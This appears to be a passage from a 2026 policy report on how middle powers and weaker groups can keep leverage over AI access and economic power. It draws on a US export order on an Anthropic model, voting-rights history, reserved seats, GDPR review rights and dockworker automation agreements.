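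On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and institutions, as *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) first reported. Foreign users had to wait. Lutnick withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access worldwide the next day. In his letter, Lutnick credited the company with taking steps to address the risks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US gov't lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, Anthropic says*.

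### How much did the order prove?

The order showed that the US government can cut off its allies' access to an American model in one evening, without consulting them and even if they have a contract with the supplier.

The 18-day cut-off of Fable didn't show how much damage a long one would do, because most users had alternatives. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Shamir considers comparable to Fable, stayed available, as did Anthropic's older models and open-weight models only months behind. Shamir points out that European governments hadn't yet built American models deeply into public administration. If a country had been using Fable to run its hospitals, the cut-off would have done much more harm. Cybersecurity was the main exception. CEPA, a think tank, argues that the order hurt the people who defend computer networks.

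It is also unclear whether foreign countries influenced the reversal. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) explains that the market values of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide adoption, so a lasting ban would have been expensive for American investors. American laboratories also employ many foreign researchers, which is partly why Shamir correctly predicted on 19 June that the ban wouldn't last. Foreigners therefore had some leverage because the companies needed them. But US officials gave Anthropic's improvements as their reason for the reversal, and they had flatly refused the only exemption an ally is known to have requested.

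### Carnegie's four scenarios

A country needs more leverage when the alternatives to the best AI are poor. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Winter-Levy and two colleagues (2026), builds four scenarios on this idea. Middle powers, such as France, India and Japan, have some influence in the world but can't match the United States or China in AI. The scenarios differ in how fast frontier AI improves and how far cheaper alternatives lag behind it (the "frontier premium").

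In the scenario Winter-Levy and colleagues call Chokepoint World, AI progresses quickly and the best models have a large advantage over the rest. Huge amounts of computing power produce big improvements, and the leading companies find ways to stop others from copying their models. The US government then has the means and a strong reason to keep the best systems to itself. Some allied agencies might get access, but the public mostly wouldn't. The researchers think the best option for some middle powers is to control something that frontier AI depends on, so that the United States would be reluctant to cut them off.

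The table applies the same reasoning to all four worlds. The winners, losers and strategies for every world except Chokepoint World are inferences from the two variables.

| Scenario | Progress | Premium | Likely winners | Likely losers | Useful strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | The US and suppliers it can't replace | Countries with nothing to withhold | Control a chokepoint |
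| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Close allies of the leader | Countries in the lower tiers | Negotiate access while building alternatives |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Countries that reorganise quickly | Countries with slow or rigid institutions | Adopt fast and retrain people |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Countries with reliable power and skilled workers | AI companies that relied on high prices | Spread cheap AI widely |

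At the end of 2026, most AI users seem closest to the Transform or Die scenario, because progress is very fast and open alternatives are good. For cyber defence, though, the situation in June looked more like Chokepoint World. A country could therefore be in different scenarios for different uses of AI.

The scenarios also help explain why experts give conflicting advice. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers should compete to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies, and that they could even lead this race. That is good advice if they can count on access to the AI. Winter-Levy and colleagues think chokepoints are valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in the dangerous ones. A country with limited money has to divide it between using AI and protecting itself against losing access.

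### Building models, alone or together

India has tried to build its own models. In 2024 its government approved about $1.25 billion over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, which subsidises computing power and supports Indian developers. *The AI Balance of Power* (Segal) reports that private investors in the United States put more than $109 billion into AI in 2024 alone, nearly 90 times India's five-year budget. A national model can still be very useful for Indian languages or for government work that shouldn't leave the country. But it can't replace frontier AI if it falls too far behind for businesses to want it, and India still needs foreign chips to train it. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) concludes from the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations, but that they don't have to depend on the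 United States or China.

Countries could share the cost of building their own frontier models. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* puts the US share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. It argues that states that can't build frontier models will have to either depend on those that can or be weaker without them. In an interview, Anton Leicht estimates that a group of allied democracies could build its own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, which is what Shamir expects Meta to invest in 2026. Shamir also notes that Meta's models still don't match those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Rich countries could therefore afford the investment together, but it wouldn't guarantee them a frontier model.

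Nobody has yet tried a project on that scale. Shamir suggests as a model the Eurofighter, a jet that Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain built together. The merger of two AI companies, Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha, is a smaller step.

A pooled project could fail if its members disagreed about who controls the model or left for a better offer, or if the United States refused to sell them chips. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can preserve real choice if they act together, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should help organise this. In June, however, Britain asked for its own exemption while the EU held separate talks.

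### Open models and domestic data centres

Singapore has taken a cheaper route. In 2023 it announced a S$70 million programme to develop language models for Southeast Asia, and its researchers have since adapted open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore can keep any model it has downloaded, but it relies on other developers to publish new ones. If the leading companies keep their best models closed and learn to prevent copying, as in Chokepoint World, new open models may fall further behind.

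A country also needs computers to run its models. The United Arab Emirates has used its money, its energy and a close alliance with the United States to attract a data centre in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes such an alliance as one of four ways to gain more control over AI. It considers this approach quick and stable, but warns that the junior partner has few options if the superpower's priorities change.

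Hosting data centres can give a country leverage because AI companies are short of computing power. Shamir reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity from a competitor, xAI. Forethought, a research organisation, therefore suggests that middle powers build data centres with frontier companies in return for guaranteed access. But Anthropic couldn't have kept such a guarantee in June. As a reader commented under Shamir's article, the location of the computers matters little because the US government controls the company.

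The US government can also limit who gets advanced chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule scheduled to take effect on 19 November, will require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The bureau's stated reason is the risk that buyers will divert the chips. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, so a Malaysian company building a data centre in Malaysia will need a licence that an American company building there can avoid. As a result, Malaysia may host a lot of computing power but own very little of it.

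### Chokepoints, markets and minerals

The Netherlands has the best-known chokepoint. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. It spent more than €6 billion over 17 years developing them, so another country can't quickly make its own. So far the Dutch government has mostly used this leverage in line with American policy, by refusing to let ASML sell the machines to China.

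The Dutch would find it much harder to use the chokepoint against the United States. ASML makes the machine's light source, a vital part, in California, so the US government could retaliate by blocking its export. Anthropic's customers lost Fable in an evening, but a ban on new machines would take months or years to reduce the supply of chips, because factories could keep using the machines they have. Refusing to service those machines would work faster, but it would also hurt chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, whose help the Dutch would want.

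A large market can also give a country leverage. Shamir argues that the US government let Nvidia sell some chips to China because China was an important customer. The same reader replies that China's importance delayed the controls but didn't end them. Customers have direct leverage over a company because it loses revenue when they leave, but they have leverage over its government only if officials care about that loss. In June, the US government was willing to let Anthropic lose a great deal.

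The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mines roughly 70% of the world's cobalt, stopped exporting it in February 2025 and later introduced quotas. The price more than doubled. This shows that a poor country can move a world market, but a cobalt shortage would hardly affect AI companies. The main buyers are battery makers, and some already make batteries without cobalt. Minerals that chipmakers need would give countries more leverage, though many of the countries that mine them send them abroad for processing, often to China.

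### Countries with nothing to withhold

Most poor countries control no chokepoint and are small customers. Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year worldwide, including $10 million from a small country whose customs office runs on the company's AI. If a dispute ends the contract, the company loses 0.02% of its revenue, while the country may be unable to clear goods at its port. Segal warns that companies could cut off weaker states in a dispute over tax or content moderation.

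A foreign AI supplier may not need to make threats to discourage a government from objecting. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) describes an imagined Latin American government that can't challenge a foreign AI system without risking the loss of financing, technical support and future updates. Officials in that position will probably raise fewer objections.

Such countries can still reduce the harm from a cut-off. A customs office can keep a second supplier, store an open-weight model and make sure its staff can still clear goods by hand. It can also train local engineers before a foreign contract ends, as Meiji Japan did. These preparations let the country refuse a supplier's bad terms, though they don't force the supplier to improve them.

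Poor countries also benefit when suppliers compete for them. Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes emerging economies as increasingly important partners and customers, and argues that the American lead gives the United States only a short time to shape how AI spreads. A government that signs a ten-year contract with one supplier gives up the benefit of that competition.

Countries can also bargain as a group. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the African Union's 55 members bought vaccines jointly, ordering 220 million doses from Johnson & Johnson in March 2021. Most of them couldn't have got such a contract alone. But deliveries began only in August, after many rich countries had vaccinated much of their populations, and some of the doses bottled in South Africa went to Europe first. A joint contract for AI could run into the same problem if the frontier AI companies ran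 short of computing power.

The African Union's 2024 continental AI strategy encourages members to invest in skills, data and infrastructure, but doesn't bind them to do so. At a summit in Kigali in 2025, African governments proposed a $60 billion AI fund, to be raised from public, private and charitable sources. The Union's treaty on data protection and cybersecurity, the Malabo Convention, came into force in 2023. It binds only the members that have ratified it, and doesn't give anyone a right to use foreign AI.

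### What do the international agreements bind anyone to do?

Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, objects that most of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that give other countries more of a voice: a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel assesses the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, but its reports are "non-prescriptive", so it can't use them to tell governments what to do. The dialogue is a forum for discussion open to every UN member. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, and the United States was one of the two countries that voted against.

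These bodies could still give poor countries modest help. A government that can't afford its own experts can use the panel's reports to question a supplier's claims. African countries also have more than a quarter of the votes in the General Assembly, although the Assembly can't order the United States or an American company to provide a service.

India hosted a summit on AI in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in its series held in a developing country. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that supports wider access to AI. Some leading companies also promised to share data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. All of these commitments were voluntary, and the June order did not violate any of them.

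The binding rules on access to AI are mostly national laws, especially US export controls. Contracts also bind suppliers, but usually excuse them when their own government forbids them from providing the service. To get firmer guarantees, other countries would need a treaty with the United States and would have to offer something in return.

### Leverage abroad and influence at home

Sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state controls or could keep running on its own, may give a government more leverage over foreign powers while reducing its citizens' influence over it. The state becomes harder to cut off from AI, but also harder for anyone else to restrain.

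Foreign suppliers now sometimes restrain how a government uses AI. Anthropic's refusal to allow domestic surveillance limited what even its own government could do with its models. This was a weak safeguard, since a government can look for another supplier, and nobody elected Anthropic. But a government that owns its model lacks even this safeguard, because it doesn't need a supplier's permission.

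India and the United Arab Emirates have both pursued sovereign AI. Indian voters can remove a government that misuses it, but most residents of the Emirates are foreigners without a vote, and Emirati citizens can't vote their rulers out either. Widespread use of AI in the Emirates doesn't give either group any say over how the state uses it.

The effect also depends on whether a national model adds to people's choices or replaces them. Feldstein and Joshi point out that activists can use AI to organise and expose corruption. Activists would lose much of that benefit if a government built its own model and then banned the others.

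In a democracy, domestic AI could instead increase people's influence. A parliament can summon the head of a national AI agency, and a court can order the agency to explain a decision. Both would struggle to get the same answers from a company abroad. Citizens can use this power only if the law lets outsiders inspect the system, and a government may refuse inspection on national security grounds.

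Citizens may also limit what their government can offer foreigners. In December 2025 Kenya signed a health agreement under which the United States would provide $1.6 billion over five years and Kenya would share health data. A consumer group went to court over privacy, and within days a judge suspended the data sharing. The ruling left Kenya's government with less to bargain with, because citizens had kept some control over their records. AI developers also want medical data, so a government that hopes to trade it for access to AI could face the same legal challenge.

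## Which political and legal guarantees have protected groups with little economic power?

The consumer group that stopped Kenya's health data deal had little economic leverage over the government, but it could go to a judge who was willing to enforce people's right to privacy. Safeguards like this are rules, rights, claims or organisations that keep a group's interests represented after its bargaining power falls. To judge a safeguard, we need to know what it guaranteed, who enforced it, what measurably changed, and how it lost force.

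### Black votes in the American South

After the Civil War, the US Constitution guaranteed Black men the vote, and federal troops protected them at the polls. In 1876, about three-quarters of eligible Black men voted in Louisiana and South Carolina. The troops left during the 1870s, but federal prosecutors kept bringing cases against people who used fraud or violence to stop Black citizens from voting. In 1894 Congress repealed the laws behind those cases. By 1910, eleven southern states had passed poll taxes, literacy tests or similar rules. Although the constitutional guarantee never changed, the share of Black southerners registered to vote stayed below 10% for decades.

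*Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (Naidu, 2012) estimates the effects of poll taxes and literacy tests by comparing neighbouring counties on either side of state borders, where voting rules differed. Poll taxes and literacy tests each cut turnout by 8–22%. The number of teachers per child fell by 10–23% in Black schools and did not clearly change in white ones. Farmland rose 3.5% in value, although the Black population fell by 4%. Naidu calculates that Black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15% of their yearly income, while landowners gained 12%. These income figures are less certain than the school figures because they depend on a model of the farm economy.

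Some historians think violence and fraud had already shut Black voters out before the laws passed. The drop in turnout at the state borders suggests that the laws still had an effect.

Landowners needed Black farm workers throughout this period. Some workers moved away, but those who stayed couldn't vote against politicians who cut their schools. This counts against the idea that institutions answer to people whose work they need. A group can be essential to an economy and still have very little say if the people who need its work also control the government.

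The Voting Rights Act of 1965 restored federal enforcement of voting rights. It suspended southern literacy tests and let federal officials register voters. It also required places with a record of low registration or turnout to get federal approval, called preclearance, before changing their election rules. In southern states that had used literacy tests, Black registration rose from 33.8% in 1964 to 56.5% in 1968.

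Cascio and Washington (2012), in *Valuing the Vote*, tested whether these votes brought money. Ending literacy tests changed the electorate most in counties with many Black residents, so they checked whether state money shifted towards those counties, using southern states without a literacy test as a comparison. For every extra 10 percentage points of Black population, a county in a literacy-test state gained about 5% more state money per person. The average county in those states gained 12.4% over the next decade and a half. A later version of the study puts the rise at 16.4%, according to Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections* (2015). Most of the money went to education, and Black teenagers in the same counties became more likely to attend school.

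White politicians made these decisions, since no southern state had a Black governor at the time. George Wallace of Alabama promised "segregation forever" in 1963, but by his next term he was courting Black voters. Equitable Growth (2020) found that the Act also raised Black workers' wages and narrowed the wage gap with white workers. So people with little economic power can use political power to gain more economic power.

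### How the Supreme Court weakened the Voting Rights Act

Preclearance was unusually strong because it kept a discriminatory rule from taking effect while its legality was disputed. By 2013 it covered nine whole states and parts of six others, according to OPB's *Racial disparities in voter turnout have grown since Supreme Court ruling* (2024). That year, in *Shelby County v. Holder*, the Supreme Court struck down the formula for deciding which places needed approval.

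Chief Justice John Roberts noted that Black turnout had overtaken white turnout in five of the six states the Voting Rights Act first covered. The Heritage Foundation's *Tenth Anniversary of Shelby County*, which defends the ruling, adds that in 2006 Congress renewed preclearance for 25 years using a formula last updated in 1975. That is a fair criticism of the formula, but high Black turnout under preclearance doesn't prove that it would have stayed high without it.

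By 2020 the gap between white and Black turnout had grown by 9 to 21 percentage points in five of those six states, according to the Brennan Center's *Racial Turnout Gap Grew in Jurisdictions Previously Covered*. Much of this growth would probably have happened anyway, because the gap grew almost everywhere. The Brennan Center compared these places with similar ones that never needed preclearance and attributes about 5 points of the 2022 gap to the ruling. But Mayya Komisarchik and Ariel White (2022) used county totals and found no fall in Black turnout, and in some tests a rise, so the ruling's effect on turnout is still disputed.

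In April 2026 the Court also narrowed Section 2 of the Act, which voters across the country had used to challenge district maps. Suppose a third of a state's voters are Black, and mapmakers spread them so that they are a minority in every district. If most white voters back a different party, Black voters may not elect any of the candidates they prefer. Before the ruling, courts could order the state to draw a district with a Black majority.

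The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) explains that challengers now need evidence that strongly suggests the state intended to give minority voters less opportunity because of their race. They must also draw an alternative map that ignores race and still meets the state's own political goals. If the state's goal was to elect more Republicans and most Black voters support Democrats, such a map will rarely exist.

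In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), Justice Samuel Alito argued for the U.S. Supreme Court's majority that the Constitution forbids only intentional discrimination in voting, so a law enforcing the Constitution can't forbid more than that. Justice Elena Kagan replied in her dissent that a racial motive is "nearly impossible" to prove.

Michigan Public (2026) names six Republican-led states whose new electoral maps split up Black communities, although Texas and North Carolina had begun redrawing theirs before the Supreme Court's ruling. Republicans describe the maps as purely partisan. In Mississippi, Black voters had won a case that should have led to special elections for the state supreme court under fairer maps, but the ruling undid that victory (Bedillion, 2026, *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win*). The number of Black members of Congress could have fallen by a record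 amount in November, but a strong election for Democrats prevented this for now (Wang, 2026, *A blue wave helped offset for now a falling tally*).

In *How a Supreme Court Voting Rights Ruling Echoes the End of Reconstruction*, Russell (2026) reports that the historian Gregory Downs sees a possible parallel with the end of Reconstruction, the period of federal protection after the Civil War. One large difference is that Black southerners can still register and vote. But in both periods the guarantee remained law after it had lost much of its enforcement.

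### Voting machines for people who couldn't read

People can have the right to vote and still find the ballot too hard to use. In Brazil in the early 1990s, 23% of adults couldn't read or write a simple note, but voters had to write a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot. In 1998, voters in São Paulo chose among 1,265 candidates for the state legislature. Officials discarded large numbers of blank and faulty ballots.

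Brazil's electoral court replaced paper ballots with a machine that had a telephone-style keypad. The voter typed the candidate's number, saw a photograph and pressed a button to confirm. If the number was wrong, the machine displayed a warning.

Voting machines were scarce in 1998, so only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters got them. This allowed Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, to measure the machines' effect by comparing municipalities just above and just below that limit. The share of ballots that went uncounted in state legislature elections was more than 10 percentage points lower in those just above it. The difference was largest where many people were illiterate.

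Brazil used electronic voting machines in its larger municipalities in 1998 and everywhere in 2002, so states with many large municipalities made most of the switch four years before the others. Health spending rose faster in the first group of states after 1998 and in the second after 2002. A general trend would be unlikely to reverse just as the machines reached the remaining municipalities. Fujiwara estimates that the machines raised health care's share of state budgets by 3.4 percentage points, which increased health spending by 34% over eight years. Poorer Brazilians rely most on public clinics. Among mothers with little education, the share who had more than seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points, and the share of babies with low birth weight fell by half a percentage point. There was no such change among more educated mothers.

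Officials mainly wanted to count votes faster and more cheaply, and poor voters hadn't campaigned for the machines. The chief designer called the fall in uncounted votes "a surprise". The machines worked for people who read poorly because voting on them required only a skill that most of those people already had from using a telephone.

Jair Bolsonaro, then Brazil's president, attacked the electronic voting machines as open to fraud, and in 2021 his allies tried to amend the constitution so that every machine would print a record of each vote. The amendment got 229 votes in the lower house and needed 308. It would not have brought back the old paper ballots, so it probably posed little threat to the gains for less educated voters.

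### Reserved seats in India and New Zealand

Reserved seats give a group its own representatives, so it doesn't have to rely on other politicians to court its votes. Since 1993 India's constitution has reserved at least a third of village council seats, and a third of council head posts, for women. It also reserves places for the lowest castes and indigenous groups, according to their share of the population. State election commissions run the council elections.

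Indian states rotate the council leadership posts reserved for women among villages, in some places by a procedure that is effectively random. Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo (2004), in *Women as Policy Makers*, used this rotation to compare 265 councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan. Councils with a reserved post invested more in drinking water, which women in both states complained about more than men did. They also invested more in roads in West Bengal, where women often asked for them, and less in Rajasthan, where roads concerned men more than women. Because spending followed women's requests in both states, the results are hard to explain by a general difference in how well men and women governed.

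Some husbands govern in their wives' names. Because the reserved posts rotate, a woman also often loses hers after one term, just as she has learned the job. Still, Lori Beaman and colleagues (2009) found that women were more likely to win unreserved seats in places that had been required to have a woman leader twice. The caste quotas have a weaker record. Thad Dunning and Janhavi Nilekani (2013) found that they had little effect on who received public benefits, perhaps because party loyalty mattered more than caste.

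New Zealand's parliament created four seats for Māori, the country's Indigenous people, in 1867, intending them to last five years. Māori would have had about 15 if seats had been allocated by population, and four members could not stop the settler majority from passing laws through which Māori lost much of their land. The number stayed at four until a 1993 law tied it to how many people register on a separate Māori electoral roll. There have been seven seats since 2002.

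Māori also had a treaty, the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi, in which the British Crown promised more than 500 chiefs that Māori would keep their lands for as long as they wished. The English text gave Britain sovereignty, while the Māori text used a word closer to "governorship", and the two sides have disputed the meaning ever since. The colonial government confiscated large areas in the 1860s, and a new land court made communal land much easier to buy. In 1877 the chief justice dismissed the treaty as "a simple nullity". Māori land ownership fell from nearly the whole country in 1840 to about 5% of it by the late twentieth century.

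After years of Māori protest, New Zealand's parliament set up the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975 to examine breaches of the Treaty of Waitangi. At first it could consider only breaches from 1975 onward, but since 1985 it has heard claims going back to 1840. The government can ignore most of its recommendations, but the tribunal's findings gave Māori an official record to use in negotiations, and settlements of land and money followed.

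In 2024 a small party in New Zealand's governing coalition introduced a bill to redefine the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi. Tens of thousands of people marched on parliament, and a committee received more than 300,000 written submissions, most of them against the bill. Parliament rejected it by 112 votes to 11 in April 2025. A minority's guarantee is weak if the majority can vote it away, as happened with many Māori seats on local councils. A 2024 law made many councils hold referendums on keeping the seats, and voters in most of the 42 areas that held one in 2025 chose to abolish them.

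### The right to have a person review a decision

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision made entirely by a computer if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Companies can still make such decisions if a contract requires them or the customer explicitly consents, but they must then let the customer put their case to a person and contest the result. Governments can also permit automated decisions by law if they add safeguards. National regulators and courts enforce the rule.

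No EU-wide figures show how many people have asked for a human review. In *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (2022) found only 19 court rulings and about 50 decisions, opinions and pieces of guidance from regulators. That is very little for four years and hundreds of millions of people, though companies may have settled many complaints before they reached a regulator.

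People have won some important cases over automated decisions. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ruled for Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed for alleged fraud, because it considered human involvement in those decisions little more than symbolic. A union and a data rights group supported the drivers. Later that year the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Without that ruling, the scoring company could have said that the lender made the decision, and the lender could have said that an employee had approved the score.

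A company can avoid Article 22 by having someone genuinely consider each case, but that person may not help much. Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. In Michigan, officials took part in many of the false fraud findings. Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed its version. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most fully automated decisions as long as people can challenge them and get a human review.

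The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. If an institution uses a high-risk AI system to help decide something like a job application, loan or benefit claim, a person harmed by the decision can ask what part the system played and what the main reasons were. The Act's duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026). People will probably get little practical use from the right before these duties start, so there is no record yet of how well it protects them.

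### The right to stay offline

Some countries also protect people who can't or don't want to deal with the state online. Since 2015, Spanish law has generally let individuals choose whether to do so. But the tax agency stopped accepting income tax returns on paper, and an association of tax advisers took the government to court. In July 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that taxpayers had a right, not a duty, to file online. By the end of the year the government had changed the law so that it could require online filing, as long as it gave personal help to people who needed it.

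France's highest administrative court ruled in 2022 that the government could require foreigners to apply online for residence permits only if it offered another way to apply for those who couldn't do so online. Denmark sends official letters electronically by default but lets people apply for an exemption, and roughly one adult in twenty has one. Applying for an exemption like this is much easier than suing, though people first have to know that it exists.

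Offline access protects people from losing a service because they can't use a website, but not from wrong decisions. An agency can still mail someone a bill for a debt they don't owe.

### Who raises AI and work in parliament?

New guarantees need politicians who will propose them. Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected about 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026 for *Meeting the Coming Wave*. They used an AI model to find the speeches that linked AI to work and to classify what politicians wanted to do about it. The model's relevance labels matched a human coder's on 97.8% of a test set.

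Only 5,317 speeches qualified, well under 1% of the total, but the share of speeches about AI that mentioned work rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% by early 2026.

| What speakers wanted | Share of all responses mentioned |
|---|---|
| Investment in AI and help to adopt it | 55.2% |
| Regulation or restriction | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation, such as income support or shorter hours | 2.3% |

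Radical-left parties were the most worried. About nine in ten of their speeches that took a clear view described AI as a threat to workers, and they most often called for regulation. Greens also mentioned threats more than opportunities, but called for investment about as often as regulation. Social democrats, whose parties grew out of the labour movement in many countries, mentioned threats and opportunities about equally and favoured investment overall. Conservative, liberal and Christian-democratic parties mostly discussed opportunities. The radical right did too, even though workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for it.

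Politicians who wanted regulation were most often concerned with copyright and protection for artists and the media (36% of that category). Software that manages workers, including on delivery and ride-hailing platforms, accounted for only 13%. One likely reason is that musicians, writers and publishers already have organisations that lobby for them.

Few politicians in the 33 parliaments are currently proposing to support people who lose income to AI. They may start to discuss compensation once more people have visibly lost work, and speeches don't show which laws will pass. The 33 parliaments are not a representative sample and include few from poor countries.

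### What lasting guarantees had in common

| Guarantee | Outside enforcement | Organised beneficiaries | Hard to repeal | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black suffrage after the Civil War | Until 1894 | Yes | Yes | Most southern voters lost it until the 1960s |
| Preclearance | Yes | Yes | Partly | Lasted 48 years |
| Brazil's voting machines | Yes | No | Partly | Still in use |
| India's council quotas | Yes | Partly | Yes | In force since 1993 |
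| Treaty of Waitangi | Very little before 1975 | Yes | No | Widely breached, partly revived |
| Māori seats in parliament | Little | Yes | No | In place since 1867 |

Enforcement by someone outside the local majority seems to have mattered most. Black southerners' right to vote and the promises made to Māori both failed while nobody enforced them effectively, and both regained some force when somebody did. Making a guarantee hard to repeal helped less than one might expect, because opponents could leave the text alone and undermine its enforcement. Organised beneficiaries mattered most when opponents attacked a guarantee, as with the treaty bill in 2025, or when someone had to pay for a lawsuit.

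Two cases don't fit this pattern. Brazil's poor voters gained from electronic voting machines without organising. The Māori seats have survived for more than 150 years even though parliament could abolish them by a simple majority. In the early decades they probably survived partly because four members were too few to threaten anyone. When a royal commission recommended abolishing them in 1986, Māori opposition helped to keep them.

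Outside enforcers can also change their minds. In the 1890s northern Republicans had other priorities and stopped defending Black voters in the South. Preclearance had organised supporters and a powerful federal enforcer, but it ended because five Supreme Court justices no longer accepted the formula behind it.

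## Which economic arrangements have kept people a share when technology replaced their work?

People who expect to lose bargaining power can try to trade it for something that lasts longer, such as a guaranteed income, land or shares. In 1960, for example, dockworkers on the US Pacific coast let their employers bring in machines, and in return the employers paid into a fund that protected the workers' pay.

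### How Pacific dockworkers sold their work rules

The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union had largely controlled how its members loaded and unloaded ships. Its rules limited the weight of each load, set a minimum size for each gang and sometimes made dockworkers handle the same cargo twice. In some gangs, four men rested while four worked. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1971), these practices gave Pacific ports the highest dock costs in the country.

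Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), the union gave up most of these rules. In return, the employers promised to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million. Regular dockworkers would get a minimum weekly income if new methods cut their work below 35 hours, and up to $7,920 when they retired. The income guarantee didn't cover hours lost to a slump in trade, and benefits would shrink if the fund ran short. If members stopped work in breach of the agreement, the employers could hold back up to $13,650 a day, roughly a full day's contribution.

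The union could bargain in 1960 because the employers needed its consent. New equipment would save them little if they still had to hire the same number of workers, and a strike could close every port on the coast.

Trade then boomed, which FoundSF's local history *Mechanization on the Waterfront* attributes largely to the Vietnam War. Work was still plentiful when the two sides renewed the agreement in 1966, so the union asked to drop the wage guarantee and divided the unused money among eligible members, who got $1,223 each. Union leaders later admitted they had underestimated shipping containers, which moved much of the packing to sites away from the docks, where members of another union often did it. By 1970, with the guarantee gone, dockworkers were working 17% fewer hours than in 1960.

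The dockworkers won a new guarantee in 1972 only after striking for 134 days, the longest dock strike in US history according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1974). The employers also agreed to pay a tax on containers that other workers packed near the ports. A federal judge ruled the tax illegal that May.

The 1960 guarantee covered only fully registered dockworkers, known as A-men. *Automation and San Francisco Class "B" Longshoremen* (Lim, 2015) describes 743 "B-men" hired in San Francisco just before the agreement, about 60% of whom were young Black men. They took the jobs that A-men left unfilled and did most of the heavy work in the ships' holds. Lim argues that employers at first raised output through heavier loads, smaller gangs and faster work rather than new machinery, so the loss of the old rules harmed B-men most. Eighty-two of them lost their registration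 in 1963 and campaigned for 18 years to clear their names and get their jobs back.

B-men had no vote in the union. FoundSF's *B Men and Automation* reports that 42% of A-men voted against the 1966 renewal, which lost in Los Angeles, Portland and Seattle. The renewal won a majority in San Francisco, where retired members could vote. Retired members had good reason to support an agreement that paid for pensions, and they no longer had to work under it.

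### The Atlantic and Gulf ports chose to keep the jobs

A different union, the International Longshoremen's Association, represents dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. In October 2024, 45,000 of them went on strike for three days. Fortune's *Dock workers reach agreement to end strike* (2025) reports that they returned to work for a 62% raise over six years, on condition that the two sides also settled their dispute over automation. In February 2025, nearly 99% of the members who voted approved the full contract, which runs until September 2030.

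The 2025 contract bans fully automated terminals, which Supply Chain Dive describes as "devoid of human interaction". The previous contract already contained this ban (S&P Global, 2023). But employers must now consult the union earlier, and a source told Fortune that ports would have to hire new workers when they introduce new technology.

The contract text, published by the employers' alliance USMX, also forbids employers to use automation or AI for clerical work. The union can ask for an outside audit of new technology. A terminal that breaks the technology rules must pay $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour. Withholding labour is probably the stronger penalty, since a large terminal might pay the fine and keep breaking the rules.

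The Pacific coast dockworkers' union has let employers automate terminals since 2008 in return for better benefits. The Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* cites a study in which paid hours grew more than twice as much at automated terminals as at others between 2015 and 2021. The Atlantic union's president has shown members a video claiming that automation cost about 600 jobs at Los Angeles and Long Beach. Both claims could be true, because an automated terminal can attract more cargo while needing fewer workers per container.

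The Atlantic dockworkers kept more of their jobs, but their protection expires with the contract. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (2025), called President Trump's support "a major boost" in reaching the settlement.

### Land and shares for Alaska Natives

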